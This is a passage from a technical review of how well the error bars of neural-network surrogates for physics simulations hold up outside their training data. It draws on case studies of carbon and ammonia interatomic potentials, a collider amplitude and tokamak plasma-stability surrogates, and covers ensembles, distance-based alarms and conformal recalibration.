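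Testing calibration outside the training range can take a lot of computing time. A test with 100 points in each of five bands outside that range needs 500 runs. Done one after another, the runs take about three weeks for an amplitude that takes an hour per point, and about 54 days for the plasma-edge code that takes 2.61 hours per run. The points furthest outside the range can also be the slowest to compute, as with the top-pair and Higgs amplitude at high energies, and the calculation may fail near some thresholds.

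Density functional theory can check the energy that an interatomic potential predicts for a few dozen atoms, but people build these potentials to simulate far larger systems, for which a reference calculation is often impractical. Researchers therefore test on smaller systems, for example by checking the energy of a stretched or compressed crystal.

### What each way of splitting the data tests

| Data held back for the test | Where the test points lie | What a good result supports |
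|---|---|---|
| A random share of the points | Among the training points | Error bars for new inputs of the same kind, if there are no near-copies |
| Whole runs | Between the training runs | Error bars for a new run of the same kind |
| A band in the middle of one variable | Between two blocks of training data | Interpolation across a hole of that width |
| Everything beyond a cut in one variable | Past the edge of the training data | Extrapolation in that variable, as far as the test went |
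| A whole device, material or chemical family | In a group that training left out | Transfer to new groups that differ about as much |

A random split into training and test data works well when the points are independent draws, as the phase-space points of an amplitude usually are. When the data contain near-copies, a random split makes the network look more accurate than it would be on new data. Suppose 40 runs of a plasma simulation supply 100 successive time steps each, and the researcher sets aside a random tenth of the 4,000 points for testing. Each test point then has about 90 points from its own run in the training set, some only one time step away, so the test measures how well the network fills in a missing time step. If the typical error is 0.01 on the test points but 0.05 on a new run, a σ that matches the test errors is five times too small for the new run, and its one-σ intervals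 would contain the true value about 16% of the time.

Putting all of a run's points in either the training set or the test set removes the problem, but a test set with a tenth of the data then contains only four runs, too few to measure coverage well. Grids cause a similar problem. If a scan varies one input in 50 fine steps and the others coarsely, a random test point has close neighbours in the training set along its scan line, while a new input usually falls between the lines.

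Near-copies of training data in a test set are hard to spot from the errors alone. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* used 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms, many of them snapshots from simulations of moving atoms, and held back a random tenth for testing. For an ensemble with random starting weights, the root-mean-square energy error was 5.9 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom on the training set and 6.2 on the test set. The study interprets this close agreement as a sign of little overfitting, but near-copies in the test set would produce it too. For most of its ensembles, the study also picked the training epoch with the lowest loss on the test set, which makes the test slightly easier.

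The study does attribute a different problem to the snapshots, which are near-copies of each other. The spread of the bootstrap ensemble was too small for the force errors even on the random test set. Each member trains on a random resample of the data, but resampling near-copies hardly changes the data, so the members probably come out too similar.

With a cut at one end of a variable, the researcher has to check that the cut applies to what the network receives. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials*, trained a potential on 90 crystals of molybdenum mixed with at most 25% tungsten, and tested it on mixtures up to pure tungsten. The natural spacing of the atoms differs by only 0.75% between the two metals, so little changes except the chemistry. (Fusion researchers have made a comparable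 shift in plasma shape to test a surrogate for tokamak stability.)

The energy error did not rise above its training level until the crystals contained more than 30% tungsten, probably because the training data already contained many atoms with tungsten-rich surroundings. The potential works from the surroundings of each atom, while the 25% figure is an average over a whole crystal. Each atom has eight nearest neighbours, and in a random mixture with 25% tungsten, about a third of the atoms have three or more tungsten neighbours.

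Leaving a whole group out of the training data, such as all the data from one device, comes closest to applying a surrogate to a new device or material. Each group gives only one independent result, so leaving out each of eight devices in turn gives eight results.

A test group labeled as unfamiliar can also contain many inputs that resemble the training data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues took a potential trained on one large materials dataset, OMat24, and applied it to another, SMAX. By their measure of distance from the training data, about 71% of the SMAX atoms lay inside the region that OMat24 covers. The average force error was 0.123 eV/Å for those atoms and 8.4 eV/Å for the rest, so an average over all of SMAX would depend mostly on the share of atoms outside that region.

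### Coverage against distance

Coverage on extrapolated inputs has the same weakness, because it depends on the range the researcher chooses to test. In the parabola example, the error beyond x = 1 is (x − 1)² and σ stays at 0.01. If the test points are spread evenly between x = 1 and x = 1.2, half of them fall within one σ. For the same network, the share falls to 10% if the points run from 1 to 2, and to 2.5% if they run from 1 to 5.

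Researchers should therefore report coverage against distance from the training data. They can group the test points by distance and give each group's coverage at one or two nominal levels, root-mean-square error, root-mean-square σ and number of points. For the parabola, this would show 100% coverage within 0.1 of the edge and 0% farther out, so a user could see how far from the training data the error bars can be trusted.

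Distance from the training data is easy to define for a model with one input. For interatomic potentials, Lysogorskiy and colleagues measure it by comparing the network's internal description of an atom with clusters of such descriptions from the training data. They scale the distance to the nearest cluster so that 1 is roughly the upper end of the distances found in training.

On held-out OMat24 structures, the median force error rose with this distance across bins that contained 99.96% of the atoms. On SMAX, it rose more than tenfold across bins that contained 82.8% of the atoms. At larger distances, the median levelled off while the worst errors kept growing. These plots show errors but not coverage. Adding the predicted σ to each bin would turn them into the report described above.

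The choice of distance measure also needs testing. One version had the higher rank correlation with force errors on both datasets (0.654 against 0.617 on SMAX, for example), but it failed to flag stretched crystals for any of the six elements tested. As an atom's neighbours move out of range, the numbers that describe its surroundings shrink towards zero, and zero lay inside the broad region that the training data covered. A coverage report based on that version would have put a crystal that was about to break apart in the band nearest the training data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues chose the other version, despite its slightly lower correlation.

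### A gap in the two-photon amplitude

Bahl and colleagues ran a gap test on the gg → γγg amplitude in 2025. They removed events from the training and validation data if the combined mass of the three outgoing particles was within 40 GeV of 200 GeV, but kept such events in the test data. Real datasets can have similar gaps where the calculation fails near a threshold, but the researchers made theirs unusually wide to create a more severe case.

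For both a repulsive ensemble and a Bayesian network, errors inside the gap in the training data were not much larger than errors over the whole test set. To imitate event generation, the researchers weighted each test event by the ratio of predicted to true amplitude and compared the resulting mass distribution with the true one. The relative deviations were at most about 10⁻⁴, whether or not the training data had the gap. The researchers attributed this to the amplitude being very flat in that mass range, and they expect significantly worse predictions where it varies more.

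The three methods gave quite different uncertainties:

| Method | Model uncertainty inside the gap | Model uncertainty outside the gap | Learned σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsive ensemble | Rose | Returned to its level without a gap | Rose inside the gap only |
| Bayesian network | Rose | Stayed raised over the whole mass range | Rose inside the gap only |
| Evidential regression | Flat | Flat | Flat |

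The ensemble came closest to the ideal, since its extra uncertainty appeared where the data were missing. Changing the networks' size and activation functions gave similar results for the ensemble and the Bayesian network. Bahl and colleagues suggest that the two differ because they learn different weights and approximate the posterior in different ways. One possible mechanism is that every prediction of a Bayesian network draws on the same weight distributions, so widening them to allow for the gap can add scatter at every mass.

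Ideally, only the model uncertainty would have risen, because the missing events added no noise. The rise in σ means that the two parts were not fully separated here either.

Evidential regression was as accurate in the gap as the other methods, so its flat uncertainty did no visible harm. This is only weak evidence in its favour, because when the error barely changes, an error bar that is correctly constant looks the same as one that doesn't respond to missing data. Testing on a steeper amplitude would distinguish the two. There is little reason to expect the error bar to widen, because nothing in the method ties its model term to the density of the data.

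The test also does not establish calibration inside the gap. Bahl and colleagues found that the uncertainty bands were considerably larger than the average deviation in each mass bin, which they interpreted as overestimated uncertainty. But errors of opposite sign cancel in such an average, so part of the excess may come from the averaging. The pulls of the events inside the gap would show whether the uncertainties are calibrated there.

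A gap in the training data tests interpolation more than extrapolation, because there are data on both sides. Suppose the target is x², with no training points between 0.4 and 0.6. A network that joins the two edges of the gap with a straight line is wrong by at most 0.01, and a cubic that matches the value and slope at both edges reproduces the target exactly. Beyond x = 1, where the training data end, there are no data on the far side to constrain the network, so the error grows without limit.

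The predictions of an ensemble's members also have to converge again on the far side of a gap, which limits how far they can diverge inside it. A gap can still be a severe test if it contains an abrupt feature, such as a narrow peak. But a good result in the 200 GeV gap does not show that the same network would have sensible error bars at energies above its training range.

### Stretching and compressing carbon

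The *Comparative study* of carbon potentials provides the clearest test of extrapolation. It trained networks on diamond, graphite and one or two layers of graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), and built four kinds of ensemble with 100 members each. These were a bootstrap ensemble, an ordinary ensemble with random starting weights, a dropout ensemble that switched off 10% of the nodes, and a snapshot ensemble made of saved states of one network, 100 epochs apart.

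The error bar was the spread of the ensemble members' predictions, with no learned σ and no recalibration. On the random test set, the four kinds of ensemble performed similarly, except that the bootstrap ensemble was overconfident. The other three had average uncertainties about the same size as their average errors.

The study then changed the spacing of the atoms in perfect crystals by up to 10% in each direction and compared the predicted energies with density functional theory. Near the normal spacing, the reference energies for graphene and graphite lay inside the one-σ band. Under strong compression or stretching, the prediction errors grew, and in many cases the predicted uncertainty did not grow as fast.

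Calibration was much worse for diamond. Most of the reference energies lay outside the band, and when the crystal was stretched, the predicted energy flattened out where the true energy rises. The training set contained 759 diamond configurations and the random test set another 84, but the atomic surroundings in the stretched and compressed crystals barely overlapped with those in the training data. Classifying inputs by material alone would not have shown this difference.

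In all four ensembles and all three forms of carbon, the predicted uncertainty (the spread of the ensemble's predictions) rose modestly as the crystals left the training region, but more slowly than the error. It then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. For graphene and graphite, this levelling off or fall became visible only when the spacing was changed by up to 20%. SchNet, a more modern potential that passes information between neighbouring atoms, was also overconfident after training on the same data, and its uncertainty levelled off in some cases.

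The cause of the low uncertainty is less clear. The networks used tanh units, which saturate (level off) far from the data, so the study examined the outputs of the last layer of these units for graphene. At a spacing of 2.0 Å, where the uncertainty was low despite a large error, the units were saturated. At 2.3 Å, where the uncertainty was high, their outputs were more spread out. But the units were also saturated near the normal spacing, inside the training data, so saturation cannot be the full explanation. Saturation also explains a plateau in the uncertainty more easily than a fall, since ensemble members that level off at different values would still disagree.

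Raising the dropout rate widened the error bars for stretched diamond but hardly changed them for compressed diamond. A researcher who tuned the rate on stretched crystals would therefore have misjudged its effect on compressed ones. At 80% dropout, the network could no longer learn the energy curve.

The study also predicted the frequencies at which the atoms vibrate. For graphene and graphite, most of the true frequencies fell inside the error bars. For diamond, the error bars were wide but still did not contain the true frequencies.

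### Bayesian potentials

In *BLIPs*, Coscia, de Haan and Welling (2025) tested BLIP, a Bayesian potential, on ammonia. BLIP adds random noise to a network's weights and learns how much to add for each input. The team trained it on 78 geometries with energies between 0 and 5 kcal/mol and tested it on 129 with energies up to 70 kcal/mol. The table compares its force results with those of four other methods, taken from a 2023 comparison by Tan and colleagues. The calibration error compares stated with observed probabilities and is 0 when they match. The rank correlation is between predicted variance and squared error.

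| Method | Calibration error | Rank correlation | Average force error (kcal/mol/Å) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.091 | 0.863 | 41.9 |
| Ensemble | 0.108 | 0.825 | 48.0 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 0.112 | 0.904 | 50.2 |
| Evidential regression | 0.120 | 0.779 | 53.3 |
| Heteroscedastic network | 0.135 | 0.693 | 53.6 |

The ordinary heteroscedastic network came last in every column, which fits the earlier argument that nothing in its loss controls σ outside the training data. Different methods did best on ranking and on calibration, but the gaps between the leading methods are modest for a test with 129 geometries of one small molecule.

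The high rank correlations show that uncertainty generally rose with the error, but it may not have risen as fast. The calibration error is an average over the whole test set, so results for geometries with energies just above 5 kcal/mol could offset results for those near 70. All five methods were also very inaccurate, with average energy errors between 11.5 and 13.6 kcal/mol, more than twice the range of energies in the training set. Error bars wide enough to cover such errors would be useful to a chemist mainly as a warning not to use the prediction.

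Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification*, tested calibration with scarce training data rather than on extrapolation. They split 7,815 titanium dioxide structures at random and trained once on 6,330 structures and once on 1,265, using the same 781 test structures both times. They compared an ensemble of five networks with two Bayesian methods, one that treats every weight as an independent Gaussian and another, called radial, that links the weights through a shared random scale. The table shows the ensemble and the radial network, with errors and σ in meV per atom.

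| Method and training set | Average error | Root-mean-square error | Average σ | Calibration error | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, 6,330 structures | 6 | 9 | 11 | 0.10 | −4.2 |
| Ensemble, 1,265 structures | 35 | 291 | about 45 | 0.20 | −3.3 |
| Radial, 6,330 structures | 21 | 38 | 21 | 0.06 | −2.2 |
| Radial, 1,265 structures | 77 | 466 | 45 | 0.05 | 58 |

With less training data, the ensemble's average error grew almost sixfold and its average σ about fourfold. The root-mean-square error, which depends heavily on the largest errors, grew more than thirtyfold. The radial network's average error nearly quadrupled, while its σ roughly doubled. So σ again grew less than the average error, although every test structure came from the same random split. The largest errors probably come from structures that lost their close neighbours when the training set shrank.

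In the last row, the radial network had the best calibration error of all and by far the worst log score. Its log score of 58 means that the average squared pull was above 100. Farris and colleagues attribute this score to large outliers with very small predicted uncertainties. A calibration curve counts a point that misses by 50σ the same as one that barely misses, so calibration error alone would have favored the radial network despite these outliers.

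### Why the results seem to conflict

Lysogorskiy and colleagues trained three potentials on the same 30,000 OMat24 structures and compared the spread of their force predictions for each atom with the actual error. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.722 on held-out OMat24 structures and 0.846 on SMAX, so the ensemble ranked errors better on the less familiar data. This looks like the opposite of the carbon study's result.

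Part of the improvement is arithmetic. Suppose σ is perfectly calibrated and the errors are Gaussian, so that each error is σ times a standard Gaussian draw z. Then

log |error| = log σ + log |z|

and log |z| has a variance of π²/8, or about 1.23, whatever the network does. If log σ has standard deviation s over the test points, its correlation with log |error| is

s / √(s² + 1.23)

The correlation is only 0.26 when σ typically varies by about 35% between points (s = 0.3), but rises to 0.80 when σ typically varies by a factor of 4.5 (s = 1.5). A rank correlation behaves similarly. Data that mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs have a wider range of errors, so equally good error bars produce a higher correlation. Lysogorskiy and colleagues partly attribute the better ranking by their distance measure to the broader range of SMAX. That broader range probably explains much of the ensemble's improvement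 as well.

Conversely, good error bars can correlate weakly with the errors on held-out data. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, found a rank correlation of 0.229 between the spread of four potentials and the energy error on 3.76 million held-out molecules. When they labelled the half of the molecules with the smaller spread reliable, the label was right for 57.6% of molecules, whereas labelling every molecule reliable would have been right for 60%.

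That comparison somewhat understates the ensemble's performance. Because 60% of the molecules counted as reliable, splitting them in half by even a perfect ranking would classify only 90% correctly, and a random ranking would classify 50% correctly. The researchers also divided the spread, but not the whole-molecule error, by the square root of the number of atoms, which may have removed useful information about size.

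A narrow range of errors cannot explain the ensemble's weak result. Mehdi and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the potential's internal description of each molecule. The 100,000 molecules it scored as most reliable had an average error of 0.49 kcal/mol, and the 100,000 it scored as least reliable had an average error of 11.3 kcal/mol. The classifier therefore separated groups whose average errors differed by a factor of more than 20, while the ensemble captured little of that variation. The test cannot show whether the ensemble's spread grows as fast as the error on new chemistry. Mehdi and colleagues leave that to future work, which could, for instance, train on carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen and test on heavier elements.

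Distance from the training data explains more of the conflict. Lysogorskiy and colleagues also compressed and stretched crystals of several elements, and the ensemble's spread in energy rose at least tenfold in both directions. The spread of the carbon ensembles also rose at first, and levelled off or fell only further out. Both results make sense if the spread shows that a crystal has left the training region but not how far it has gone. An ensemble will then pass a test that checks only whether the spread rises, but may fail one that tracks the spread further out.

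How researchers build an ensemble also affects its calibration. In a second experiment, Coscia and colleagues took a potential that others had trained on a large dataset and trained it further on 1,024 snapshots of silica glass. On held-out snapshots, an ensemble of four such potentials had a calibration error of 0.247, compared with 0.032 for BLIP, although the ensemble ranked the errors slightly better (0.676 against 0.602). Ensembles did far better on ammonia, even though those inputs were much less familiar. The silica ensemble probably did worse because its four potentials all started from the same pretrained weights and stayed too similar.

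The last difference is that SMAX tested forces, while the carbon study's extrapolation test used the energies of perfect crystals. When a perfect crystal of diamond or graphene stretches evenly, symmetry makes the force on every atom zero, and a potential that respects the symmetry also predicts zero. Its force errors would therefore be zero at every spacing, even where its energies were badly wrong. A test on forces alone would have missed the failure that the energy test found in stretched diamond.

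## Can a surrogate recognise inputs on which its error bars will fail, and what can be done then?

A surrogate can often identify inputs on which its error bars will fail, but correcting those error bars is harder. Warning signals that take little compute usually rise where the surrogate's errors are large, but they are much less reliable for estimating the size of those errors. A scientist who gets a warning can run the simulator at that input, recalibrate the error bars on a few new simulations, or retrain the network with more data from the risky region.

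### Ranking inputs and sizing errors

Suppose a network's typical errors at three inputs are 0.1, 0.5 and 4, and its predicted standard deviations there are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The predictions rank the inputs correctly, so a scientist with time for one simulation would run it at the third input, where the error is largest. But the error bar there is ten times too narrow. No single correction factor can fix all three error bars, because they need factors of 1, 2.5 and 10.

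Some researchers use predicted uncertainties only to rank inputs. *ELMO* (2026) describes a surrogate for instabilities at the edge of a fusion plasma and uses its predicted uncertainties as relative scores for choosing the next simulations, not as calibrated intervals. That seems wise, since the intervals are too narrow. Vakhshouri (2026) reports in *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* that ELMO's 68% intervals cover 62% of test cases and its 95% intervals cover 86%.

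A signal can also be calibrated without giving the size of an error or an interval for it. Mehdi and colleagues trained a classifier on an interatomic potential's internal description of molecules to return the probability that a prediction is unreliable, meaning its error exceeds 1.64 kcal/mol. These probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 0.04 on average. For the 23.9% of test molecules on which the classifier was at least 90% confident, it was right 93.2% of the time. A chemist can use the probabilities to decide whether to accept a prediction. The classifier learned from errors on molecules like the test molecules, so these figures may not carry over to new chemistry.

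### Two alarms and their thresholds

Ensemble spread is the most common alarm. It needs no new simulations, but it misses any error that all the networks share.

The other common alarm is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in units of the data's own variation. If m is the mean of the training inputs and S is their covariance matrix, the distance D is given by

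D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

With one input, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With several, it also accounts for correlations between them. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. A new point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in both has a D of about 1.5. A point 1.5 above in one and 1.5 below in the other has a D of 6.7, because such combinations almost never occur in the training data.

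The distance treats the training data as a single cloud, so an input in an empty gap near the middle gets a small value. It also does not use the outputs, so it can be large for an input that is far from the data in a direction that hardly affects the output.

A researcher can turn either signal into an alarm by calculating it on familiar held-out data and setting the threshold at a high percentile. With the 99th percentile, about 1% of familiar inputs cause a false alarm. If only 42 familiar cases are available, the researcher can use the largest value among them as the threshold, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 43. This does not control how many bad predictions the alarm catches, because that depends on the unfamiliar inputs.

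### A change in plasma shape

Vakhshouri tested both alarms and several repairs in November 2026. A tokamak confines hot plasma in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. The pressure falls steeply near the plasma's edge, and if it falls too steeply, an instability can grow there. Slow codes calculate the instability's growth rate for a given equilibrium, a state in which the plasma's pressure balances the magnetic forces.

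The main dataset is public and contains 38,879 equilibria resembling those of the European tokamak JET, with growth rates from 0 (stable) to 0.59. Vakhshouri trained five simple networks on this dataset, averaged their predictions, and added 90% intervals by split conformal prediction. On a random split, the intervals covered 89.9% of test cases, with a half-width of 0.016.

For a harder test, Vakhshouri trained and calibrated only on the 70% of equilibria with the lowest triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma's cross-section is, and tested on the other 11,664. Coverage fell from 90.1% on held-out cases from the low-triangularity group to 85.3% on the new shapes, and the average error rose from 0.0083 to 0.0106.

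This failure is fairly mild, and coverage varied more with growth rate than with shape. With one interval width for all cases, coverage was 94.7% for stable equilibria, 95.0% near the stability boundary, and only 78.4% for growth rates above 0.2. Calibrating separately in bins of the predicted growth rate raised the last figure to 88.4%. The strongly unstable equilibria would therefore have had poor error bars even without a change of shape.

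Vakhshouri wrote down hypotheses and pass criteria before seeing any results.

| Question | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do the intervals hold on a random split? | 89.9% coverage | Passed |
| Does the new shape push coverage below 85%? | 85.3% | Not met |
| Does weighting the calibration data help under a milder shift? | 89.0% became 91.1% | Passed weakly |
| How many new cases does recalibration need? | Little gain beyond 30 | Settled near 30 |
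| Do the alarms detect the new shape? | Scores of 0.63 for spread and 0.73 for distance | Mixed |
| Does calibration by growth rate help the most unstable cases? | 78.4% became 88.4% | Passed |

The hypothesis that failed outright underestimated the surrogate. Others overestimated performance, mostly that of a more elaborate network that Vakhshouri had built. That network explained 88.0% of the variation in growth rates, compared with 93.3% for the simple networks. A finer input grid at the plasma edge was expected to cut its error by 10% but cut it by 4%. After another fix, the network fell 0.0005 short of its accuracy target.

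The more accurate a surrogate was on familiar shapes, the lower its coverage on the new shapes, which fell from 88.0% for the least accurate of the four to 85.3% for the most accurate. A plausible reason is that an inaccurate network already has wide intervals, which leave room for some extra error. Four networks on one dataset are not much evidence, but they suggest that improving a surrogate's accuracy can make its error bars more likely to fail on unfamiliar inputs.

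Vakhshouri works for dataquanta LLC, which funded the study, and the paper calls the user "the customer". The company therefore has an interest in the method's success. The public dataset and the list of failed predictions make the results more credible, although readers have to ask the author for the pre-registration and the code.

### What the alarms caught

Each detection score in the table is the area under a curve of hit rate against false-alarm rate. It equals the probability that the alarm is higher for a randomly chosen new-shape case than for a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect alarm would score 1, so 0.63 is weak and 0.73 is moderate.

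But most predictions for the new shapes were still good, so an alarm that ignored many of them was not necessarily wrong. In an analysis not planned in advance, Vakhshouri tested how well the alarms identified cases that fell outside their intervals. The spread scored 0.86, and 92% of the cases it flagged were outside their intervals. However, it flagged only 2% of the new-shape cases, so it caught about one in eight of the misses.

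The distance alarm flagged 22% of the new-shape cases. The two alarms together flagged 22.7%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.9% on familiar data. Vakhshouri proposes sending flagged cases to the physics code. Coverage on the remaining cases was 92.5%.

These figures imply that the flagged cases included about 60% of all the misses, and that about three in five of the flagged predictions were inside their intervals, so the simulator would have run for them unnecessarily. Flagging by spread is precise but catches few failures, while flagging by distance catches more but triggers many unnecessary simulations.

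### When running the simulator pays

Running the simulator on an input leaves only the simulator's own errors, but it uses some of the time the surrogate saved. If the network and the alarm take almost no time, sending 22.7% of inputs to the simulator limits the speed-up to a factor of 4.4.

For a slower network or alarm, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, derived the break-even point. Let r be the network's computing time and g the alarm's, each as a fraction of the simulator's. Routing saves time only if the share of inputs sent to the simulator is below

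(1 − g − r) / (1 − r)

One test used a simulation of a collapsing star in which a network replaced the calculation of how neutrinos interact with matter. With r = 0.17 and g = 0.391, the break-even share is 53%. The distance alarm sent a median of 96.8% of the grid cells to the exact solver, so the simulation ran slightly slower than without the network. An alarm based on ensemble disagreement was a better detector, but it still sent 94%.

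The alarm was mostly correct, because each output of the network became part of its next input, and small errors pushed the simulation into states far from the training data. The distance alarm was nearly perfect at detecting large errors (a score of 0.996) but weak at detecting small ones (0.66). Routing stopped the simulation from crashing, but the small errors that got through accumulated until the density was 19.9% too low after 6,000 steps.

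A collider amplitude surrogate does not have this feedback, because it evaluates each phase-space point independently. Routing should therefore work much better there, as long as few points trigger the alarm. For surrogates that do step forward in time, *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) uses a different alarm. It compares one network step over a time span with two steps of half that length, and calls the solver where the results disagree.

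A scientist can also use the decision at stake to choose which inputs to send to the simulator. In another part of the study, Vakhshouri checked 42 operating points of a plasma against a maximum acceptable growth rate. He accepted a point if the surrogate's whole interval lay below the limit, rejected it if the whole interval lay above, and ran the physics code BOUT++ only if the interval straddled the limit. BOUT++ took a median of 16.7 minutes per point.

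Depending on the limit, this settled between 43% and 98% of the points without running BOUT++, and none of the 289 resulting decisions was wrong. These decisions reuse the same 42 points at many limits, so they are much weaker evidence than 289 separate tests. All 42 points also lay between training points, where the intervals were already calibrated.

### Recalibrating on a few new cases

A scientist who expects to query the surrogate many times about a new design can recalibrate its intervals with a small set of simulations of that design. This is ordinary split conformal prediction, with calibration cases of the new design chosen at random. The training data can come from other designs.

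Vakhshouri repeated this on 200 random draws of new-shape equilibria.

| New cases | Average coverage | Half-width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.055 |
| 30 | 90.3% | 0.026 |
| 100 | 90.4% | 0.024 |

With ten cases, the rule for a 90% interval bases the width on the largest of the ten errors, which varies a lot between draws and is often very large. With 30 cases it uses the 28th smallest error, so one or two outliers no longer determine the width. This is why most of the gain comes by 30 cases.

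Average coverage doesn't show the risk to a single user, who has only one set of calibration cases. In the worst 5% of the 30-case sets, coverage was 82% or lower. The ranking argument behind conformal prediction gives about 80% for any network, so the low coverage is not due to the surrogate. A user who needs a firmer guarantee has to run more simulations, even though they will hardly narrow the interval.

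Simulating 30 cases for recalibration takes about eight hours at 16.7 minutes per run. Sending 22.7% of questions to the simulator instead would use 30 runs after about 130 questions, so recalibration needs fewer runs in a longer campaign. But its guarantee holds only on average over the new family, and no longer applies if the designers move on to another shape.

### Weighting the old calibration data

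Weighted conformal prediction is meant to avoid new simulations by reusing the old calibration cases, with more weight on those that resemble the new inputs. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* for when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. The weight w(x) is the density of new inputs at x divided by the density of old inputs there.

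The method then sets the interval width from the weighted errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that intervals widen if the shift makes difficult inputs more common and narrow if it makes easy ones more common.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested density-ratio weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five inputs. They resampled the test data to shift two of the inputs, which reduced coverage of the ordinary 90% intervals to 82.2%. Weighting with the known density ratio restored coverage to 90.8%. When they instead estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new, unlabelled ones, coverage was 91.0%.

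Weighting reduces the effective amount of calibration data to roughly

(Σw)² / Σw²

If ten of 100 calibration cases have a weight of 9 and the other 90 have a weight of 1/9, the 100 cases are equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones. Coverage is still right on average, but it varies more from one calibration set to another.

The intervals can become infinite because the error at the new input is unknown and could be anything. The method therefore adds it to the list as an infinite error, with its own share of the weight:

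w(x) / (w(x) + sum of the calibration weights)

If the new input's weight, w(x), makes up more than 10% of the total weight, the 90% interval has no upper limit. With 99 calibration cases whose weights average 1, this happens when w(x) exceeds 11.

In the plasma test, every calibration case had a triangularity of at most 0.356 and every new case had a higher one. The calibration density is therefore zero wherever the new cases lie, and the true density ratio is undefined there. A classifier can separate the two groups almost perfectly, which gives the new inputs enormous weights and the calibration inputs almost none. Weighting returned infinite intervals for all but about 35 of the new cases (99.7%). Vakhshouri calls this the correct answer, and it at least doesn't overstate what is known, since the calibration cases contain no direct evidence about errors at the new shapes.

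Under the milder shift, where the groups overlapped, 7.7% of the weighted intervals were infinite. An infinite interval always contains the true value, so these inflate the 91.1% coverage. Without them, coverage was about 90.4%, still close to the target. Unweighted intervals had already covered 89.0%, so there was little undercoverage to correct.

Estimated weights cause problems well before the overlap disappears, because they become extreme where calibration data are sparse (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026, *KMM-CP*). The paper's method caps the weights, and a selective version declines new inputs that the calibration data don't support. On molecular classification benchmarks, the paper reports a coverage error less than half that of existing approaches. When the method declines an input, the user has to run the simulator or do without an answer, as with an infinite interval.

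A deterministic simulator always gives the same output for the same input, but this guarantees the method's main assumption only if the surrogate receives everything the simulator uses. Vakhshouri's BOUT++ surrogate received the shapes of two profiles across the plasma but not the plasma's shape or the size of its pressure. Two machines could therefore have the same surrogate inputs but different growth rates, and reweighting the inputs cannot correct that.

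### Machines missing from the training data

The BOUT++ surrogate predicted a growth rate of 0.11 for JET, a tokamak missing from its training data, while BOUT++ gave 1.81. The spread alarm detected the problem. The spread was 4.8 to 9.9 times its reference level for JET and two other tokamaks also missing from the training data, NSTX and ITER, and 0.6 to 1.1 times that level for three equilibria in the training data.

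The distance alarm flagged all six equilibria, including the three familiar ones, because the rest of the training data came from essentially one plasma geometry. Vakhshouri notes that six cases are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The surrogate trained on the JET-like dataset rejected all five real equilibria that Vakhshouri gave it. The one from the American tokamak DIII-D was the most interesting, because its summary quantities, such as current and field, all lay inside the training range. The five networks still disagreed, with a spread of 0.053, above the threshold of 0.030. The pressure in the real plasma was more concentrated towards the centre than in a typical training case, which a check of the summary quantities would have missed.

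Vakhshouri had no reference growth rates from the same code for these machines, so this test cannot show how wrong the declined predictions were. Results for SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building, provide indirect support. The JET-trained surrogate ranked SPARC equilibria by growth rate in roughly the reverse order of BOUT++, with a rank correlation of −0.52, and its alarm declined those cases.

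Vakhshouri also withdrew an earlier result, a rank correlation of 0.69 between ensemble spread and error reported in a conference abstract. One of the networks had not finished training when the ensemble was scored. With all networks trained, the correlation on familiar data was about zero. A half-trained network probably disagrees most with the others where it is most wrong, and it also makes the average prediction worse there, so spread and error rise together.

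The alarm can still be useful despite the corrected value. Errors on familiar data were nearly uniform, so they differed too little to rank, and one interval width was adequate for all cases. The same spread did separate familiar machines from unfamiliar ones, and the errors of those two groups differed greatly.

### From Alcator C-Mod to SPARC

Another fusion surrogate has error bars that rank its errors well but are imperfectly sized. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction*, Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how fast a plasma drifts up or down out of position. The original code takes about three minutes per equilibrium, and the network takes 35 milliseconds on one processor core. The training data came from 10,162 equilibria of Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT, and 8,734 synthetic ones for SPARC.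 Commonwealth Fusion Systems funded the work and employs one of the authors.

The error bars came from the spread of five networks, with no recalibration. The rank correlation between spread and Mahalanobis distance was 0.73, but both could rise on inputs where the predictions are accurate. Comparing the spread with actual errors is more informative. The mean error was 3.1 per second in the quarter of test cases with the lowest spread and 18.3 per second in the quarter with the highest.

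The spread was roughly the right size on average. It exceeded 25 per second in the highest quarter, and Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 25 would have a mean absolute error of 20. Coverage still fell as the inputs became more extreme.

| Test cases | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| C-Mod | 89.2% | 94.1% |
| SPARC | 86.8% | 92.3% |
| SPARC, very elongated or high-pressure plasmas | 81.4% | 88.7% |

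In the last row, the 90% intervals missed almost twice as often as they should have. The spread widened in the right places but not by enough.

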